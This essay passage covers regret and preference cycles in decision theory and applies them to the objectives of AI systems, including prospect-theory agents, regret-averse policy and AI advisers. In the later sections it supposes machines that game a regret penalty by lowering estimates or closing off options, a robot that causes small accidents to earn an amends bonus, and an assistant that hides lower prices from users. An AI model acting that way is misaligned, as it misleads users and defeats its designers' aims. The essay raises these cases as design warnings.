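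Rewriting outcomes also removes preference cycles. The philosopher John Broome described a man called Maurice who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks refusing would be cowardly. If "home, having refused Rome" and "home, having refused the mountains" are separate outcomes, Maurice can value them at 3 and 0, with Rome at 2 and the mountains at 1, which ranks all four without a cycle. The same method works for the four spinner tickets, with "W, having refused Z" at the top and "W, having refused X" at the bottom.

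### How finely to describe an outcome

Splitting outcomes in this way works too easily, as *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) shows with an investor called Herb. Herb's only aim is a higher return, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and likes it when the alternative is Renault. He chooses Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat. If we count buying Fiat instead of Renault and buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen as different outcomes, his preferences become transitive, like Maurice's. We can do the same to any cycle, so without a limit on how finely we describe outcomes, transitivity rules nothing out, and everybody maximises something, whatever they do.

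The economist Amartya Sen gave a more sympathetic example. A polite guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake. If the host first removes the largest slice, the middle one becomes the largest, so the guest takes the smallest. No fixed score for each slice can produce both choices. Describing the slices as "largest" and "second largest" avoids this problem, but then the two plates share no option that could test the guest's consistency. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, therefore find that the guest is only trivially consistent.

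Redescribing the outcomes in Allais's paradox using a worked-out theory of regret or disappointment can preserve the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. Regret theory, for example, produces those choices when separate draws resolve the gambles, but it then violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. When a single draw resolves both gambles, the theory satisfies Savage's version of the axiom but no longer produces the choices.

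To avoid the danger of emptiness, Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, but the mere presence of Volkswagen presumably isn't. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), Broome discusses a view that allows any single preference and criticises only certain combinations. The proposed limit creates a problem for this view because applying it requires judging which single preferences are reasonable.

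Regret falls between the two cases. Filipović imagines that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly because he had refused to climb one. If feeling silly is enough to make a new outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. If it isn't enough, regret may not be either, since it too is a feeling about a rejected alternative. A designer therefore can't use Broome's test to decide whether to include regret until someone has settled whether caring about regret is rational.

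James Dreier tried a gentler test of whether Maurice really cares about what he turned down. For example, Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers "home, having refused Rome" to the mountains, though Maurice could never face that choice. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, answers with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as Maurice's, but Dreier's question compares the wrong pair of options for her. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes a person's description of the options as given and does not assess whether it is fair. Filipović would stop splitting outcomes and accept that only some kinds of decision require transitivity, so the requirement might apply to Herb but not to Maurice.

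The triviality objection is weaker against a machine than against Herb. Herb can invent a new outcome after the event to excuse whatever he did, but a designer has to fix the list of outcomes and the size of the penalty for regret before training starts. An objective fixed in this way rules out most behaviour, so it isn't trivial, though it could still be a bad objective.

### Results of actions nobody took

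A penalty for regret is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on results the machine may never observe. A program that trades shares can look up how the shares it rejected went on to perform. The can-collecting robot can't look up how many cans it would have found while it was waiting, and a program that recommends treatments never gets data on how the same patient would have fared on the other drug. The machine then has to be scored against an estimate of the missing result. If training can change the estimate as well as the behaviour, the easiest way to reduce regret is to lower the estimate for the rejected option. A designer can prevent this by training the estimates separately, for accuracy alone.

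Regret is also harder to assess when a decision has several steps, because the result of the rejected action depends on what the chooser would have done next. *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone, 2005) extends regret theory to such decisions by treating them as a game that people play with themselves, in which they have to guess how they would have behaved. A machine with a good simulator has an advantage here, since it can return to the point of choice, take the rejected action and run its own policy from there.

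Even with perfect information, a machine penalised for regret can gain by closing off good options before it chooses. The forum post *Choice begets regret* compares three people with the same preferences. Liam has the highest satisfaction of the three, 300 as a well-paid software developer, but also the most regret, 700, because running a spaceship company would have brought him 1,000. Suppose a machine's score is satisfaction minus a fifth of regret. Liam's life scores 300 − 140 = 160, but the same life would score 300 if the spaceship company had never been possible. To prevent the machine from raising its score this way, a designer would have to measure regret against a list of options that the machine can't shorten.

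### Training on a prospect-theory score

Prospect theory is easier to build into an objective, because it compares results with a reference point that the designer can set. Velez (2026), in *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, trained two kinds of agent to cross a grid with a cliff along its bottom edge. At each step a gust of wind might push the agent one row towards the cliff, so paths higher up were safer but longer. One kind maximised expected return and the other a prospect-theory score.

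The second agent needed a different training method. Most reinforcement learning relies on the return being a sum of rewards, which lets the learner improve its estimates after every step. But the prospect-theory score of a whole trip isn't the sum of the scores of its steps. For example, a trip might gain 100 and then lose 60. With the usual parameters, the gain is worth 57.5 and the loss −82.6, so scoring each step separately would make the trip worth about −25. Scored as a whole, the trip is a gain of 40, worth about 26.

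The weight people give a chance of winning also depends on whether it is presented in stages or as a single figure. They give a 10 per cent chance of a prize a weight of about 19 per cent. If winning takes two such chances in a row, multiplying the weights gives 3.5 per cent, but people who see the overall chance of 1 per cent as a single figure give it a weight of 5.5 per cent.

Velez therefore used a method that Lepel and Barakat published in 2024. The agent completes a batch of crossings with its current policy. The program totals the reward for each crossing, counts the total as a gain or a loss from the reference point, and weights it according to its rank in the batch. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring crossings more likely. However, every step in a crossing receives the same score, so it is hard for the agent to learn which step affected the result.

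In the first grid, each step carried a penalty of 1, a fall carried a penalty of 30, and the chance of a gust was 10 per cent. The ordinary agent took a middle path 57 per cent of the time, while the prospect-theory agent took the safest path 79 per cent of the time. When losses counted no more than gains, the prospect-theory agent still took the safest path 58 per cent of the time, because it gave too much weight to the small chance of falling. A language model facing the same grid took the safest path 70 per cent of the time.

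The prospect-theory agent could also take more risks than the ordinary one. In another grid, reaching the goal gave a reward of 100 and falling gave 3, and the ordinary agent always took the safe path. Velez set the reference point near the risky path's best possible return, so the safe path's return counted as a loss. The prospect-theory agent then took the risky path 28 per cent of the time.

That reference point comes close to regret, but it doesn't depend on whether the wind would have blown the agent off the risky path that time. To score actual regret, the program would have to store each gust and replay it on the path the agent didn't take, which is possible in a simulated grid but seldom elsewhere.

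### Regret-averse public policy

A planner can avoid the problem of unseen results by working with groups of people instead of individuals. If researchers assign a treatment at random, they can estimate how each group would do with it and without it, even though nobody sees both results for the same person. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, build an objective on such estimates. A group's regret is the gap between how it fares under a policy and how it would have fared under the treatment that suits it best. The planner chooses the policy that minimises the average of

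(regret)^α

over the whole population. If α is 1, this is the same as maximising average welfare. If α is greater than 1, large regrets count disproportionately, as they do in the theory of Loomes and Sugden.

Their example is a German mentoring programme for adolescents. It improved the job prospects of those from poorer backgrounds and worsened the prospects of the rest, perhaps because it replaced time with parents or other useful activities. If the planner may not consider family background, because doing so would be illegal or seem unfair, the only choice left is what share of all the adolescents to mentor. The last column below, calculated from the researchers' other figures, is the average that a planner with α = 2 minimises.

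| Share mentored | Regret, poorer group | Regret, better-off group | Average regret | Average squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.026 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.023 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.024 |

A planner who maximises average welfare mentors everybody. With α at 2 the best share to mentor is 88 per cent, and with α at 3 it is 82 per cent. Manski's health service also divided its patients between treatments, but it did so because it didn't know whether the new drug worked. Here the planner knows the effects and divides people only because the two groups need opposite things.

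Squaring the regrets also makes the best policy easier to compute from data, and Kitagawa and colleagues applied the method to an American job-training scheme and a trial of aspirin for stroke patients. So regret can be part of a workable objective, but it is doubtful that including it improves the mentoring policy. Cutting mentoring from 100 to 88 per cent takes it away from about one in eight of the poorer adolescents, who gain a lot from it, to spare the better-off a smaller harm. In this case, evening out regret conflicts with evening out people's prospects.

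### Whether acting on regret is rational

Loomes and Sugden defended acting on regret by pointing out that the feeling is real. A person who knows they will feel regret and consistently takes it into account is reasoning like someone who considers the likely headache before opening a third bottle. Rationality does not require people to ignore any of their own experiences.

Their critics reply with the money pump argument. Suppose someone has circular preferences among the four spinner tickets and holds ticket W. They pay a trader 10p to swap it for X. They then pay 10p each time to swap X for Y, Y for Z and Z for W. After four trades they hold W again and have lost 40p. Many philosophers take this as proof that preference cycles are irrational.

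Loomes and Sugden answered that the critics misread the preferences. Preferring X to W means preferring to choose X and reject W when those are the only two options. Someone who knows that the trader has all four tickets faces a different choice, and their preferences between pairs don't commit them to trading in a circle. This protects anyone who foresees the later offers. It gives less protection against a trader who reveals one ticket at a time, since each offer then looks like a choice between two. A machine that deals with thousands of strangers would need a further rule, such as never paying to get back a ticket it has given up, but that rule would sometimes stop it from acting on its regret-based preferences.

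In *Regret Theory: A Bold Alternative to the Alternatives* (2015), Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker reject this defence of regret. They accept that regret is useful when it teaches people something. When there is nothing to learn, as after a fair lottery, they regard it as irrational self-harm because it adds suffering to a loss that nobody can undo.

Both sides may be right about people. It can be unreasonable to feel regret over a fair lottery, yet reasonable for someone who can't help feeling it to avoid the lottery. The disagreement matters more for machines, because Loomes and Sugden's defence assumes that the feeling already exists, and a machine without feelings has no regret to take into account. If a designer adds a penalty for regret, the penalty creates the problem that the machine then avoids. The useful part of regret is learning from what another action would have brought, and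 this doesn't need to be in the objective. Regret matching in poker already uses such comparisons to find better actions, while the program's objective is still to win money.

### A concern for what turns out best

The philosopher Wilkinson (2024), in *Regret Aversion*, defends regret aversion without relying on feelings, so the defence could apply to a machine. Wilkinson uses the term to mean roughly a preference that the option one chooses should turn out better, or a lot better, than the alternatives would have. Especially in moral decisions, this preference can express some concern for doing what is in fact best, alongside the usual concern for what is best on average.

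An abstract from the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting in Brisbane, adds a second argument, about tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion. The gamble saves a million people on average, so maximising the expected number of lives saved means taking it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people find this fanatical. A regret-averse person can refuse the gamble because saving the 1,000 is almost certain to turn out better. Designers of powerful systems have reason to want a machine that refuses such gambles, though capping the utility of any outcome would also make it refuse them.

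This kind of regret aversion is nearly the reverse of the 1982 theory, because it favours the option that is more *likely* to turn out better. With the four spinner tickets, it produces the opposite cycle, with W preferred to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W.

Transitivity therefore fails, at least if likelihood alone decides between options. According to the abstract, regret aversion does violate several plausible principles of rationality, but the abstract leaves open whether that counts against regret aversion or against every decision theory so far proposed. In the earlier, more cautious version, Wilkinson argues that any plausible way of giving some weight to what is objectively best has the same problems.

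The weight a machine gives to what turns out best matters a great deal. If there is a 60 per cent chance that Schroeder's ten trapped miners are in the left-hand shaft, blocking that shaft is more likely than not to turn out better than blocking neither, but it saves six miners on average instead of nine. A machine with a strong concern for what turns out best would risk all ten lives for the chance to save the tenth miner. Wilkinson defends only a partial concern, and a designer would need to know how strong it should be before putting it into an objective.

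### Agent-regret

Bernard Williams used the term agent-regret for the regret a person feels about something because he did it. Neither a formula for payoffs nor a concern for the best option describes this feeling. In Williams's example from the 1970s, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver made no bad decision, so his decision regret is zero. Yet he will feel differently from any bystander because he did it, and he may want to make amends. Other people will tell him that he wasn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too readily and drove on untroubled.

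A system with no feelings can't have agent-regret in Williams's sense, but it could still do some of what the feeling leads people to do. A delivery robot that knocks someone over without any fault in its driving can stop, call for help, stay at the scene and report what happened. To do this, it needs to record that it caused the accident, separately from whether it was at fault.

Putting this into a reward takes care. A large penalty for causing harm gives the robot a reason to leave risky jobs to somebody else, even if that person would do them worse. A bonus for making amends gives it a reason to cause small accidents and then fix them. The designer therefore has to make sure that causing harm and then helping never scores more than causing no harm. Even then, the robot's apology wouldn't mean what the driver's does, partly because the family wants to know that the death weighs on him.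 If anyone has agent-regret after the robot's accident, it will be the people who built it or sent it out.

### Regret after following or refusing AI advice

People can also feel regret about a machine's part in their own decisions. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares, with free advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. Every story ended badly, for some participants because they had followed wrong advice and for others because they had rejected correct advice. Participants then rated their regret and their willingness to use the same source again, on scales from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

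| | Regret | Would use the source again |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | 4.10 | 1.86 |
| Followed the expert's wrong advice | 3.96 | 2.04 |
| Rejected the AI's right advice | 3.93 | 3.56 |
| Rejected the expert's right advice | 4.07 | 3.95 |

Stachowicz and Idzikowska predicted that people would regret following wrong advice more if it came from a human than from an algorithm, but found no significant difference. Participants were somewhat more willing overall to use the expert again than the algorithm, but not specifically after following wrong advice. Willingness to use the source again differed greatly only between participants who had followed advice and those who had rejected it. We can learn little from this about the effect of following advice, because the advice was always wrong when people followed it and right when they rejected it.

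The regret figures are also weak evidence, because the stories were imaginary and answers to the two questions that made up the regret score were poorly correlated. Still, the results give no reason to expect users to feel a special regret for having listened to an AI adviser. The other column is a reason for caution about training an adviser on whether people come back. Sensible advice can turn out wrong through bad luck, and an adviser that loses users each time this happens is learning from luck, much as Loewenfeld's agents did when principals withheld their bonuses.

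### The machine's regret and the user's

Using regret as an objective is less of a problem if the regret is the user's. A machine that minimises its own regret treats the gap between what it got and what it might have got as bad in itself, while one that considers its user's regret treats the user's feelings as part of the result, like their money or time. The machine then needs no feelings of its own, and Loomes and Sugden's defence applies because the user will actually feel the regret.

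Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to buy a flight today for £200 or wait. If it waits, there is a 70 per cent chance that the price falls to £150 and a 30 per cent chance that it rises to £290. Waiting looks better because it costs £192 on average. But the user says that they would pay £40 to avoid the regret of having waited and lost, and that they wouldn't mind missing a price fall. With that regret included, waiting costs the equivalent of 192 + 0.3 × 40 = £204, so the assistant should buy today. The added £12 represents Bell's extra attribute, but it is based on the user's own figure instead of a general theory of regret. It is safer to ask the user for this figure than to assume one, because people vary so much in how they respond to missed results.

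The assistant shouldn't learn that figure by trying to reduce the regret that users later report. People have less to regret if they never find out what they missed, so an assistant trained this way could learn to hide later prices, show fewer options or make the rejected flight sound worse than it was. Keeping quiet about a lower price may be kind when the ticket is non-refundable, but it cheats a user who could still cancel and rebook. It is better for the user to state the figure in advance and be free to change it. A user who agrees with Bleichrodt and Wakker can set it to zero, and the assistant will then wait for the cheaper ticket.
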